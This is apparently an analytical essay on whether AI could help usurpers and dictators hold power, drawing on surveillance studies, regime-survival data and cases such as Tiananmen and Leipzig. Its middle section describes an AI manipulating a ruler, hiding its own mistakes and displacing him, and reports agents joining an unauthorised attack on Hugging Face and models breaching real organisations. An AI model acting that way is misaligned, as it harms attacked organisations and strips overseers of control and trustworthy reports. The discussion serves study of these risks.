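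A government can also leave people some room to complain. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that China often makes unwelcome information slow or troublesome to find instead of banning it. The state can then watch what people discuss while making it harder for them to organise. In *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, Qin, Stromberg and Wu studied 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions about corruption, strikes and protests. These posts gave the government much useful information, but Weibo also had a drawback for the government, because strikes and protests were more common where more people used it.

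Some people in China also spoke out in the early weeks of Covid. Lu, Pan and Xu, in *Public Sentiment on Chinese Social Media during the Emergence of COVID-19*, found bursts of both criticism and support when the government locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and again when the doctor Li Wenliang died on 7 February. A ruler can learn from such outbursts what people are angry about, though perhaps too late to prevent the anger.

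Some kinds of data may become more plentiful under repression. The economist David Yang and his colleagues found that Chinese companies gain an advantage in facial recognition because the police give them huge amounts of surveillance data, according to Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022). Cameras can record people's faces even when those people are afraid, because they still have to go out in public. A ruler can use cameras to find out who attended a meeting, but they are much less help in finding out which of the people who stayed at home would join a revolt.

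A ruler's propaganda may also distort the AI systems he relies on. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies how state control of the media affects the AI systems behind chatbots. In an audit covering 37 countries, described by Fortune (2026), four American models tended to describe countries with little press freedom more favourably when researchers asked in the local language instead of English. This could help a dictator persuade his subjects, but it could also mislead him if he asked such a system what they thought of him, because the answer might reflect what his own newspapers had printed.

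Eddie Yang's result is the best evidence for the argument from ignorance, but he measured how accurately a program censors posts, not how long governments last. A more capable model might not have the same weakness if it were trained on text from many countries, since that text would include complaints from people who were free to make them. The Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without reliable knowledge of public opinion. Poor information makes it harder for a ruler to see a revolt coming, which matters most if people have a reason to revolt and a way to act together.

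### A ruler captured by his own AI

Harari had become less certain that AI would favour dictators by the time he wrote *Nexus* (2024). He still thinks it might make centralised government work better, because computers could process information that overwhelmed Soviet officials. But in the Spotmedia interview he says the greatest threat to autocrats has usually come from their own subordinates. No democratic revolution overthrew a Roman emperor, but emperors were always in danger of being killed or controlled by their subordinates. A dictator who gives AI too much power could also become its puppet.

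Harari thinks dictatorships are much more exposed to this danger than democracies. An AI system that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In a dictatorship it would only need to manipulate "a single paranoid individual". SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to Harari's book, explains that subordinates have gained control of rulers before by isolating them and controlling what they heard. An AI system that summarised every intelligence report could do much the same. It might leave out evidence of its own mistakes, or make an honest adviser look like a traitor.

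A ruler could protect himself by using several AI systems from different suppliers and having each check the others, as past dictators set rival secret police forces to spy on one another. He could also keep trusted people to gather information independently. These precautions would help against a fault in one system, but would be much less useful if all the systems had the same fault or cooperated against him.

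Recent events give some reason to doubt that such systems would stay within their orders. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations, according to Anadolu Agency. Similar systems would have to be much more reliable before a ruler could safely give them control of his police and army, although neither company's agents were trying to take over a government.

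The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people through punishment, but nobody can imprison a software agent or frighten it into confessing, and it may be able to copy itself or move abroad. They also depend on loyalty to the nation or the party, which Veitch thinks an AI system can only imitate. He adds that governments that justify their rule by economic growth have a strong reason to adopt AI, but if AI replaces workers, they may face many unemployed and resentful citizens.

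Veitch is right that threats and patriotism would not control a machine, but a ruler might not need them. An AI general that reliably followed orders would be useful even if it felt no loyalty, and engineers can retrain, test or switch off a system without threatening it. Veitch expects autonomous systems to develop in ways that nobody can align with a regime's values, but he does not show that they must. His prediction therefore depends largely on whether people learn to build aligned AI.

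Harari's argument gives reason to doubt that a usurper would stay in charge, but if the usurper's AI did displace him, the people would not get their power back. The AI could keep the usurper's cameras, weapons and files on every citizen. Finnveden and his colleagues warn that its control might then last far longer than the usurper's.

The danger could still help his subjects if it made him cautious. He might refuse to let machines command his army or run his secret police. He would then go on needing soldiers and officials, who could disobey or overthrow him.

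### Would the ruler's values survive in software?

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson argues that an agent that lived forever would not necessarily keep the same values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Individual people change their values too. Hanson adds that software "consistently rots". A program may stop working properly when the machines and other programs around it change, and each repair can make the next one harder.

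The comparison with firms and nations does not settle the question, because a dominant institution run by copies of one AI system might have no new members or competitors to change its values. Software rot, in which an unchanged program fails because its surroundings change, is a more serious problem. The error correction that Finnveden and his colleagues describe would not prevent this, because it only preserves the program exactly. If engineers keep updating the program, they may alter its aims by mistake. Testing each update would reduce this risk, but nobody has yet kept an advanced AI system in charge of anything for even a few decades.

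Software also rots slowly. Some banks still use programs written decades ago. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that control could last for thousands of years than against the claim that it could last for the rest of a dictator's life.

Hanson also argues that immortality alone would not let an AI system take over the world, because many immortal systems could go on competing with one another. He thinks the only scenario MacAskill offers that might put one system on top is "foom", in which a single AI system improves so rapidly that it soon surpasses all of humanity together, and Hanson considers that unlikely. If Hanson is right, a usurper would probably still face rivals with similar technology, but that would not stop the usurper from holding one country.

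Hanson does think power could become dangerously centralised in another way. MacAskill has suggested that humanity might spend centuries debating its values before making irreversible choices, and that international rules might limit how far one country can outgrow the rest. Hanson replies that any authority strong enough to enforce this could also freeze the world's values. A body created lawfully to prevent lock-in might then gain the lasting control that a usurper would want.

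## Whether the way power was gained predicts how long it lasts

If taking power by force or fraud weakens a government, governments that began that way should fall sooner than those that began lawfully. Political scientists can partly test this with the records they have compiled on hundreds of regimes and leaders. But most of their studies compare one kind of dictatorship with another, and few compare usurpers with rulers who took office lawfully.

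### Revolutions and other autocracies

The largest difference in these records is between autocracies that began in social revolution and most other autocracies. Lachapelle and colleagues studied 355 autocratic regimes between 1900 and 2015. According to *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, 71% of the revolutionary regimes lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19% of the others, and the revolutionary regimes broke down at barely a fifth of the others' yearly rate. A news summary, Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*, gives average lifetimes of nearly 40 years for revolutionary regimes and about 15 for the others.

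If the risk of a regime ending were constant from year to year, these percentages would correspond to an annual risk of about 1.1% for revolutionary regimes and 5.4% for the others. At the lower rate, a regime would have roughly a one in three chance of lasting a century and a 3% chance of lasting 300 years. No regime on the list has lasted nearly long enough to test these estimates. The longest-lived that has ended, Mexico's, ruled for 85 years.

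The 71% figure seems to rest on eighteen of the twenty revolutionary regimes, because the main dataset leaves out the short-lived governments of Finland and Hungary. Five of the eighteen, those in Cambodia, Afghanistan, Nicaragua, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, fell within thirty years. Eritrea's and Rwanda's had not yet reached thirty years in 2015. Treating those two as unfinished cases gives 71%, and adding Finland and Hungary lowers it to 64%. Eritrea's and Rwanda's governments have since passed thirty years, so by a simple count 13 of the 18 regimes lasted at least that long, or 13 of 20 with Finland and Hungary.

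Nine of the twenty regimes were still in power when the book appeared in 2022: China, Vietnam, Cuba, Algeria, Iran, Angola, Mozambique, Eritrea and Rwanda. Algeria is a doubtful case because its army cancelled an election and pushed out the president in January 1992. If that coup counts as the end of the regime, it lasted just under thirty years.

Revolutionary regimes might last longer for some other reason, such as oil wealth. Lachapelle and colleagues checked this with Cox regressions, which compare regimes that have already lasted equally long and estimate how much a given characteristic multiplies their risk of falling. The percentages below are converted from their published coefficients. A figure of 25% would mean that revolutionary regimes faced a quarter of the risk of otherwise similar autocracies.

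| What the researchers allowed for or changed | Relative risk of revolutionary regimes |
|---|---|
| Income, growth, population and oil | 26% |
| The same, comparing regimes within one region | 18% |
| The same, comparing regimes within one country | 21% |
| Income, growth, population, oil and regime type | 39% |
| Finland and Hungary added | 35% |
| Finland and Hungary added, allowing for regime type | 52% |
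| Six longest-lived revolutionary regimes removed | 47% |
| Six longest-lived removed, allowing for regime type | 71% |

The comparison within countries best supports Lachapelle and colleagues' theory, because any features of a country that help all its governments last can't explain why its revolutionary regime outlasted its other autocracies. They also found that revolutionary regimes faced coup attempts at a little under 60% of the rate of similar autocracies.

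Controlling for regime type weakens the result, but it is unclear whether researchers should control for it. Regimes with a ruling party tend to last, and revolutionary regimes usually have one. If the revolution created the party, controlling for the party removes part of the revolution's effect, which is why Lachapelle and colleagues call this control "post-treatment". But some revolutionaries had a strong party before the revolution. Vietnam's communists founded theirs in 1930, 24 years before they took power in the north, and it might have governed durably even if they had won power more easily.

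The result depends on few cases. Once the researchers allowed for regime type and removed Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam, the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This is a severe test, because it removes the theory's best evidence. If the eighteen regimes were a random sample, 13 long-lived ones out of 18 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about half to nearly nine-tenths. Even the bottom of that range is well above 19%. Revolutionary regimes have probably been more durable than most autocracies, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

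A 2021 correction to Lachapelle and colleagues' article only fixed the identifier of their data file, so it does not affect any of these results.

### Coups and autocoups

Most usurpers never lead a revolution. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu, 2024) compared 141 leaders who entered office through a coup with 72 who extended their own rule through an autocoup. On average, the coup leaders lasted about 5.4 years after taking power, and the autocoup leaders lasted about 10.8 years after their lawful terms should have ended. After allowing for the economy, population, political violence, the level of democracy and the leader's age, Zhu estimated that a coup leader's risk of being forced out at any given time was 2.42 times that of an autocoup leader. The difference was especially large soon after the seizure of power.

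Zhu, of the University of Essex, posted the paper online in June 2024 without naming a journal. Zhu personally compiled the list of autocoups, and other researchers may disagree about what belongs on it. For example, it includes Xi Jinping, for whom China's legislature removed the presidential term limit in 2018. Some scholars prefer a milder term, such as "incumbent overstay", for leaders who follow legal procedures, and some of these leaders may not have broken any written rule.

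This ambiguity is part of Zhu's explanation. A president who wins a court ruling or a referendum can claim to be acting legally, which makes it harder for opponents to justify removing him. Everyone also knows he will stay in charge, and he doesn't have to replace the whole government. A colonel who has seized power may still have to settle with his fellow officers which of them will rule. After the 1973 coup in Chile, the commanders planned to rotate the presidency, but Augusto Pinochet kept it until 1990.

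All this is plausible, but Zhu measured how long leaders lasted, not how legal people thought their actions were. Experience in office could also explain much of the difference. By the time an autocoup leader overstays, he has usually survived at least one full term, during which weaker presidents have lost power. He also knows which generals he can trust. A coup leader is often new to government when the comparison starts counting his time in power. A fairer test would compare autocoup leaders with coup leaders who had already ruled for, say, five years.

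Both groups also exclude leaders whose seizures failed. Zhu counts 86 successes in 106 attempted autocoups between 1945 and 2020. A separate dataset records 245 successes in 491 attempted coups between 1950 and 2023. If failures count as zero years in power, the average attempt yields almost nine years for an autocoup and less than three for a coup. This comparison is rough because Zhu counts an autocoup as successful only if it holds for six months, while the threshold in the coup dataset is seven days. For anyone deciding whether to seize power, the risk of failure makes a coup look much less attractive.

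The evidence for the argument from precedent, that one coup invites the next, is weak. Bolivia had 23 attempted coups in this period, Argentina 20 and Sudan 17, and eleven countries account for 154 of the 491 attempts. Successful plotters may have inspired later ones, but poverty or a divided army could also explain why coups recurred in the same countries.

### Lawful rulers

Zhu also compares lawful and unlawful entry more directly, using Archigos, a dataset of world leaders. Between 1945 and 2015, 158 of the 308 leaders who entered office irregularly also left it irregularly (51%), compared with 213 of the 1,472 who entered by the normal route (14%).

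These figures measure how leaders left, not how long they stayed, so they support the view that usurpers are insecure less strongly than they appear to. A prime minister's election defeat after two years counts as a regular exit, while a dictator's overthrow by rebels after thirty years counts as an irregular one. Leaders who enter lawfully also include most leaders of stable democracies, where hardly anyone leaves by force. Comparing only dictatorships removes some of this difference. Zhu cites one such comparison by Sudduth and Bell (2018), who argue that irregular entry does not necessarily make removal more likely and that some forms of it may protect a leader.

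The most useful figures on regimes come from Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *New Data Set*, which covers 280 autocracies that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It sorts regimes mainly by who controls policy, leadership and the security forces: a ruling party, the officer corps, a royal family or one dominant man. The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was only 8 years for military regimes and for personalist ones, in which a single ruler decides almost everything.

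Monarchies were far more durable than military regimes. About 2% of monarchies fell in a typical year, compared with about 13% of military regimes. If those rates stayed constant, 55% of monarchies would last thirty years, but fewer than 2% of military regimes would. Lachapelle and colleagues also found, in the regressions that allowed for regime type, that being a monarchy lowered the risk of breakdown more than beginning in revolution did.

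A king who inherits his throne takes power lawfully by his country's rules, so monarchies are one of the few lawful groups available for comparison. The comparison is imperfect because the records begin in 1946, when many royal houses had already survived for generations, and because usurpers founded some of them. Reza Shah of Iran, for example, was an army officer who displaced the previous dynasty by force, and his son then inherited the throne.

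Elected governments do not have such a clear advantage. In Márquez's figures, which measure forms of government rather than particular regimes, competitive elections have a half-life of about 17 years. That figure includes many new democracies that quickly failed. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes which mix democratic and autocratic features break down more often than full democracies or full autocracies. They suggest that a mixed regime may allow its opponents too much freedom to frighten them into silence, but not enough to give them a fair chance of winning office.

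A president who rigs an election but leaves some newspapers and opposition parties alone has created this sort of regime, so it seems odd that autocoup leaders do so well in Zhu's comparison. One reason may be that Zhu compared them only with coup leaders, whose hold on power is insecure. Zhu's control for democracy also assumes that the risk rises or falls steadily from one end of the democracy scale to the other, so it would miss a danger that peaks in the middle.

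### How the unit and the ending affect the figures

Army officers and former officers governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979. Geddes and colleagues divide these years into three regimes. General René Barrientos led an alliance of officers and civilian groups until 1969, senior commanders then ruled together, and Hugo Banzer took over in 1971 with the support of right-wing officers and two parties. Military rule lasted fifteen years, but these three regimes lasted an average of five years each.

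The same choice affects the worldwide figures. Geddes and colleagues report that dictators last an average of about 7 years before being ousted, roughly half as long as the average regime. An unbroken period without democracy, which may contain several regimes, has a median length of 23 years in one other dataset and 28 in another. Someone could therefore cite 7 years to argue that usurpers fall quickly, or 28 to argue the opposite, even though both figures cover many of the same dictatorships.

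Between 1946 and 2010, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also changed the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell were replaced by another autocracy. A usurper's fall is therefore weak evidence that his country will return to lawful government, even when his regime falls with him.

A regime can also be short-lived without being weak. Military and personalist regimes had about the same median lifetime, but many juntas left by agreement and very few personalist rulers did. Military regimes ended more often through elections or rule changes made by insiders than through coups, uprisings or invasions. Officers who give up the government still have an army to command and can often bargain for their safety. Personalist rulers have less to go back to. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, 69% of them were exiled, imprisoned or killed soon after losing office, compared with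 37% of the leaders of party regimes. More than 80% of personalist regimes ended by force.

Zhu's averages also combine different endings. Of the 141 coup leaders in the comparison, 70 were forced out, and the other 71 died, retired, handed over power or were still in office. Zhu's estimate of relative risk treats those 71 as unfinished cases, so it is better evidence of insecurity than the average of 5.4 years.

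### Does the route itself make the difference?

A group strong enough to win power in a difficult way may also be strong enough to keep it. Suppose strong and weak groups are equally common, and that once in power, strong ones have a 2% chance of losing it each year and weak ones have a 10% chance. Suppose also that 60% of strong groups win a revolution against a functioning army but only 10% of weak ones do, while half of each kind succeed in a palace coup, where surprise matters more than strength.

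In this invented example, six of every seven successful revolutionary groups would be strong, compared with one in two successful coup groups. The average risk of losing power in the first year would be about 3% after a revolution and 6% after a coup. A researcher would find that revolutionary governments fell half as often, even though neither route had made any group stronger or weaker.

The comparison within countries doesn't solve this problem, since two groups in one country can differ greatly in strength. To separate the effect of how a group took power from the effect of its strength, researchers would need to measure each group's unity and armed support before it took power, preferably including groups that tried and failed. Seizures of power that succeeded or failed by accident, such as when an assassin's bullet narrowly missed, would be even better evidence. Such cases are rare,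 and a sample of eighteen revolutions is too small to contain enough of them.

The period also matters. Djuve and colleagues found that coups ended regimes unusually often in the 1840s and 1850s, the 1930s, and the 1960s and 1970s. A junta that took power in 1965 therefore faced a risk of being removed by a coup that one in 1900 largely escaped, regardless of how each took power. Regime turnover also varies widely by country. The records contain 45 regimes for Bolivia and 43 for Mexico since 1789, but only 7 for Sweden. They also show that poverty and slow economic growth make breakdown more likely. Coups happen disproportionately in poor countries, so coup governments are probably fragile partly because of the countries they govern.

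The dataset could support a better test of whether a regime's origin predicts how long it lasts than a comparison of regime types. Djuve and colleagues record how each regime ended and usually treat its last day as the first day of the next one. A researcher could therefore compare how long regimes lasted after coups, uprisings or foreign invasions with how long they lasted after a peaceful change of rules in the same country or decade. This would show more about how force relates to duration, but it would not settle the role of legitimacy.

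### Testing legitimacy itself

None of these datasets records whether people thought a new ruler had the right to govern. The closest substitute is how the ruler gained power, but it is a poor measure of legitimacy. Revolutionaries broke the old rules as completely as any junta, yet many had followers who believed deeply in their cause. If legitimacy makes power last, the revolutionaries' long survival might support the consent theorists. It counts against those theorists only if they hold that breaking the rules itself brings a ruler down.

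Testing the theory would require measuring people's belief in a ruler before the outcome was known. After a regime has fallen, the ruler's supporters have good reasons to deny that they ever believed in him. Surveys during his rule have the opposite problem, since frightened people may praise him. Researchers would also need to ask the right people, because the opinions of a few thousand officers may matter more in a coup than those of millions of farmers.

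Zhu's comparison comes closest to testing whether an appearance of legality helps a leader stay in power, because autocoup leaders often keep one and coup leaders usually don't. Autocoup leaders last longer, as Weber would have expected. But they also already control the army and the treasury, and we can't tell from these records how much of the difference is due to that control and how much to apparent legality.

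### What a forecaster could use

The evidence does not support a single rate of collapse for illegitimate power. Pooling all 355 autocracies in the study by Lachapelle and colleagues gives an estimate that about 22% last thirty years, which is much too low for a revolutionary regime and much too high for a junta. The differences in survival between illegitimate routes to power are at least as large as any these records show between lawful and unlawful rule in general.

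A forecast should therefore start from the kind of seizure. An AI-enabled coup by a sitting president would most resemble an autocoup, and one by officers or company executives would most resemble an ordinary coup. Neither group would normally have fought a civil war together or built its own army, as the founders of durable revolutionary regimes did. On the historical record alone, both would be much less secure than Castro or Mao. But every ruler in these datasets needed people to fight, collect taxes and carry out orders, so the rates are a good guide only if rulers still need people for those tasks.

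## Whether a ruler would still need soldiers, officials and workers to obey

In 1989 two communist governments faced crowds too large for ordinary policing. In June China's leaders sent their army into Beijing, and most of the soldiers obeyed. In October East German officials assembled thousands of armed men in Leipzig but never ordered them to attack, and the regime collapsed within months.

### Beijing and Leipzig

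Students began gathering in Tiananmen Square in April 1989 to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reformer the party had forced out of its leadership. The government declared martial law on 20 May, but crowds surrounded the first army columns, argued with the soldiers and fed them, and the troops withdrew to the outskirts. Xu Qinxian, the general commanding the 38th Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. Seven retired senior officers signed a letter asking the army to stay out of the city.

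These refusals did not spread far enough to stop the crackdown. Deng Xiaoping and the other party elders sidelined Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, who opposed martial law. They brought in perhaps 200,000 soldiers, many from distant provinces, who had heard only the official account of the protests. Xu's army went in under another commander, and on the night of 3 June it shot its way towards the square from the west. Estimates of the dead range from the government's figure of about 240 to several thousand.

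In Leipzig, people had been marching on Mondays after prayers at St Nicholas's Church. About 70,000 came on 9 October. The authorities had around 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen ready. East Germany's leaders had also publicly supported the killings in Beijing, so many people on both sides expected a massacre. Some militiamen did not report for duty. The conductor Kurt Masur, two other local figures and three party secretaries wrote an appeal for calm, which the city broadcast over its loudspeakers. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief for the district, phoned Egon Krenz in Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer, and told his forces to hold back.

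Larger crowds marched on the following Mondays. The party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, on 18 October. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, and the communists lost a free election in March 1990.

The two cities differed in several ways. Deng had the authority to settle the argument among China's leaders, and the army received a clear order. Honecker was 77 and had recently had surgery, his colleagues were already planning to remove him, and local officials had to decide for themselves whether to use lethal force. The Leipzig militiamen would have been attacking people they worked with, while many of the soldiers in Beijing were strangers there. East Germany's rulers had also depended on the Soviet army, which had crushed an uprising for them in 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev kept it in its barracks.

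Nobody ordered the soldiers in Leipzig to fire, although people often describe it as a case of soldiers refusing to. The leaders could not be sure that their men would obey or that killing would end the protests, so the possibility of refusal restrained them before many people had refused. Armed robots run by AI would have removed the doubt about the militia, but somebody would still have had to give the order, and Hackenberg was reluctant to.

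### Why discontent surfaces suddenly

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran tried to explain why almost nobody saw the East German collapse coming. He argues that people under a dictatorship hide what they want, which he calls preference falsification. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must be protesting before they will join in. Their threshold falls if they come to hate the government more or fear it less.

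Kuran imagines a society of ten people. One of them always protests. The second and third will join once 20% of the population is protesting, the fourth at 30%, the fifth at 40%, and so on up to the ninth at 80%. The tenth never joins. At first only one person protests, because 10% is not enough for anybody else. Then the second person has a bad experience with an official and becomes willing to join at 10%. He joins, which brings in the third, then the fourth, until nine of the ten are protesting.

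If the third person's threshold had been 30%, the protest would have stopped at two people. Nobody could have told these two societies apart beforehand, since in both, one person was protesting and nine looked content. In a survey a few months after the Wall opened, 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Soldiers and police have thresholds too. An officer who disobeys alone goes to prison, as Xu did, but one who disobeys with half his regiment may be on the winning side. As Kuran accepts, the theory explains sudden collapses better than it predicts them, because nobody can observe the thresholds in advance.

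The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million. It had informers in the Leipzig church groups and knew who the dissidents were, but the regime fell anyway. Better surveillance could still help a ruler if it let him act earlier. In Kuran's example, police could stop the protest by arresting the first two protesters, without knowing what the other eight think.

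### How often refusal works

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to bring down a government, expel an occupier or break away from a country. They report that 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its whole aim within about a year of its peak. The average nonviolent campaign had around 200,000 participants, four times as many as the average violent one. Large peaceful crowds are also more likely to include relatives and friends of the people sent to stop them.

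The comparison doesn't prove that nonviolence caused the difference. People may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak or reluctant to use violence, and take up arms where marching would get them killed. The list also leaves out resistance that the police broke up before it grew into a campaign, so a new protest movement's chance of bringing down a ruler is well below 53%.

The success rate has since fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth gives a peak of about 65% in the 1990s and a figure below 34% for the years after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8%. Chenoweth suggests several causes:

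- Campaigns became smaller. Average participation at the peak fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010.
- Organisers relied more on marches and less on strikes, which cost a ruler more.
- Social media helped people to gather quickly without building an organisation that could survive arrests, and gave the police a record of who had come.
- More campaigns had a violent fringe, which frightened off supporters and gave the police an excuse.
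- Governments learned from one another how to divide a movement without committing the sort of massacre that turns soldiers against them.

Chenoweth gives more weight to changes in the movements than to the governments' skill. The decline was under way before many police forces had useful AI, so AI can't explain most of it.

Separate figures seem to support this. According to an article by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, summarised by Democracy Digest, the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since then. They regard mass protest as the main threat to such regimes today and think digital tools help rulers counter it. But coups also became rarer after the Cold War, which would lengthen the average even without digital tools.

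Chenoweth found that no campaign had failed after 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, but later identified exceptions, including Bahrain in 2011. The protesters there were mostly Shia, and the Sunni monarchy had help from Saudi troops. The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, notes that Bahrain bans Shia citizens from its security forces and has staffed its police mostly with Pakistanis. Police with no relatives in the crowd have less reason to disobey, and robots would have no such ties. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post about military technology and democracy, describes autonomous weapons as an extension of this old strategy of recruiting outsiders.

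### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence on what AI adds to surveillance comes from Chinese police purchases. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, went through almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. In one of them, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The study measured unrest using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, which recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

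They first showed that police buy AI in response to unrest. They compared prefectures, which are units of local government roughly the size of a large county. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it rather than anticipating it.

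The effect of the purchases was harder to measure. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so places with more AI could have more protests even if AI prevented some of them. Beraja and colleagues therefore used variation in the weather. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, local thunder or rain affects whether people in a particular place protest too. The researchers used a statistical program to search 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted unrest. They then checked whether weather that favoured protest had less effect where the police already owned more AI.

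Good protest weather raised unrest less where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation improvement in protest weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock of AI was one standard deviation higher, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was at least half where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference. AI that public hospitals, schools and banks had bought made no clear difference either, which counts against the idea that richer or more modern local governments just have fewer protests.

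Buying AI also led police departments to hire fewer people a year later and to put a larger share of recruits in desk jobs instead of on patrol. Two years after an AI firm won its first contract from a security agency in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had released about ten more software products (49% more) than it otherwise would have. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting, so Chinese repression helps pay for tools that other governments can buy.

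The main estimate is fairly imprecise, and two of its four versions are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Unlike the weather, AI purchases were a choice, and a police department that bought AI may have changed its tactics in other ways at the same time. Beraja and colleagues checked some other explanations, including police hiring and the ambitions of local politicians, and the result held up. They also rely on news reports of unrest, although they argue that Chinese censors have mostly left coverage of local unrest alone.

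A more basic limit is that a thunderstorm was enough to prevent this unrest. A tool that deters people who would stay at home because of rain might do little against city-wide protests like those of 1989. But most large protests start small, so preventing minor ones could matter more than their size suggests. The study cannot settle this, because it did not measure whether any regime survived longer. Beraja and colleagues say they do not believe that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

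### The people behind surveillance in Xinjiang

AI can read text messages and track people's movements without paid staff, which a *Foreign Affairs* article excerpted by CNAS (2020), a Washington research institute, describes as an advantage over the Stasi's methods. But in Xinjiang, where Chinese surveillance has been most intense, the authorities hired enormous numbers of people while they installed the technology.

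The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted advertisements for about 90,000 police and other security jobs there in the year from August 2016. Many of the recruits staffed thousands of small new police posts, a few hundred metres apart in the cities. The authorities also sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of mostly Muslim families. Officials collected much of the data in the computers by visiting people's homes. Human Rights Watch examined an app they used and found that they had to enter details such as a person's blood type, height and religious habits.

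Acting on the results then took more work. According to leaked documents, the central platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706. Other officials had to find these people, transport them, and guard and feed them for months or years.

Nobody outside the government knows reliably how many people are involved, and advertised jobs are not always filled. Visitors since about 2020 have reported fewer checkpoints, which could mean that the government now relies more on cameras, or that people are too frightened to need as much watching. But the early years suggest that surveillance can increase a ruler's need for enforcers if he intends to act on what it finds.

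### The last mile

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that however much an autocrat learns from AI surveillance, he still relies on people to coerce his subjects, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Lian earlier studied the false alarms that such systems produce, but the risk of disobedience would remain even if every alarm were correct.

In two Russian cases, surveillance led to punishment only because police, prosecutors and judges all did their part. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes a 15-year-old girl in southern Russia who got 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing "Navalny", the name of the opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, on a bus stop that anti-extremism officers were monitoring. A pensioner in Astrakhan got three years of restricted freedom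 for writing "No to War" on buildings, after the authorities identified him from surveillance footage. Any of the officials involved could have lost the file or decided that the case was not worth pursuing, but in these cases they cooperated.

Rulers can also use AI to watch the people who work for them. Civil servants have often been able to resist abuses of power quietly, by leaking documents or working slowly, because politicians could not see everything they did. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that AI can now combine records that governments used to keep in separate systems, so leaders can find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers.

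China has tried something similar against corruption. Gunitsky describes a system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to drop it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it exposed. The officials could resist because Beijing still needed them to run the country. Monitoring makes it more dangerous to be the first to disobey, but somebody has to punish those who do, and a ruler can't dismiss everyone at once unless he has replacements.

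### Replacing the soldier who might refuse

Autonomous weapons could replace some of the soldiers and police a ruler depends on. In 2016 the political scientist Heather Roff pointed out on Duck of Minerva, an academic blog, that people had debated these weapons almost entirely as tools of war, although a dictator might want to use them at home. She starts from the theory that leaders stay in office by rewarding a "winning coalition" of supporters whose backing they need. Soldiers and police expect pay and status, and they may abandon a ruler who stops providing them. Machines don't need these rewards, and they wouldn't stop obeying because of a disagreement over policy. Roff adds that a ruler with such machines could intimidate even the members of his coalition instead of buying their support.

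Roff considers the objection that no ruler has ever managed without a large bureaucracy. She replies that every earlier system of terror relied on people, who are corruptible and fickle, so we can learn little from history about a system that doesn't rely on them. This is a fair reply to the claim that automated repression is impossible, but it gives no reason to think such repression is close, and Roff presents her argument as a hypothetical.

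By 2026 armies had automated much of the work of finding targets. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* describes Maven, an American system that combines satellite images, drone video and other data to suggest what to strike. A handful of operators can do in seconds what took thousands of people two decades ago. An American intelligence official told *Wired* that output had grown from fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven to more than 5,000 a day during that year's war with Iran. Maven was not fully autonomous, but the Pentagon had asked for $54 billion in its 2027 budget for autonomous and remotely operated forces.

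Human operators are a weak safeguard when they have to review targets quickly. If 50 officers split 5,000 targets over a ten-hour shift, each would have six minutes per target. They could still refuse to take part, but would have little time to notice that a particular target was a journalist's house.

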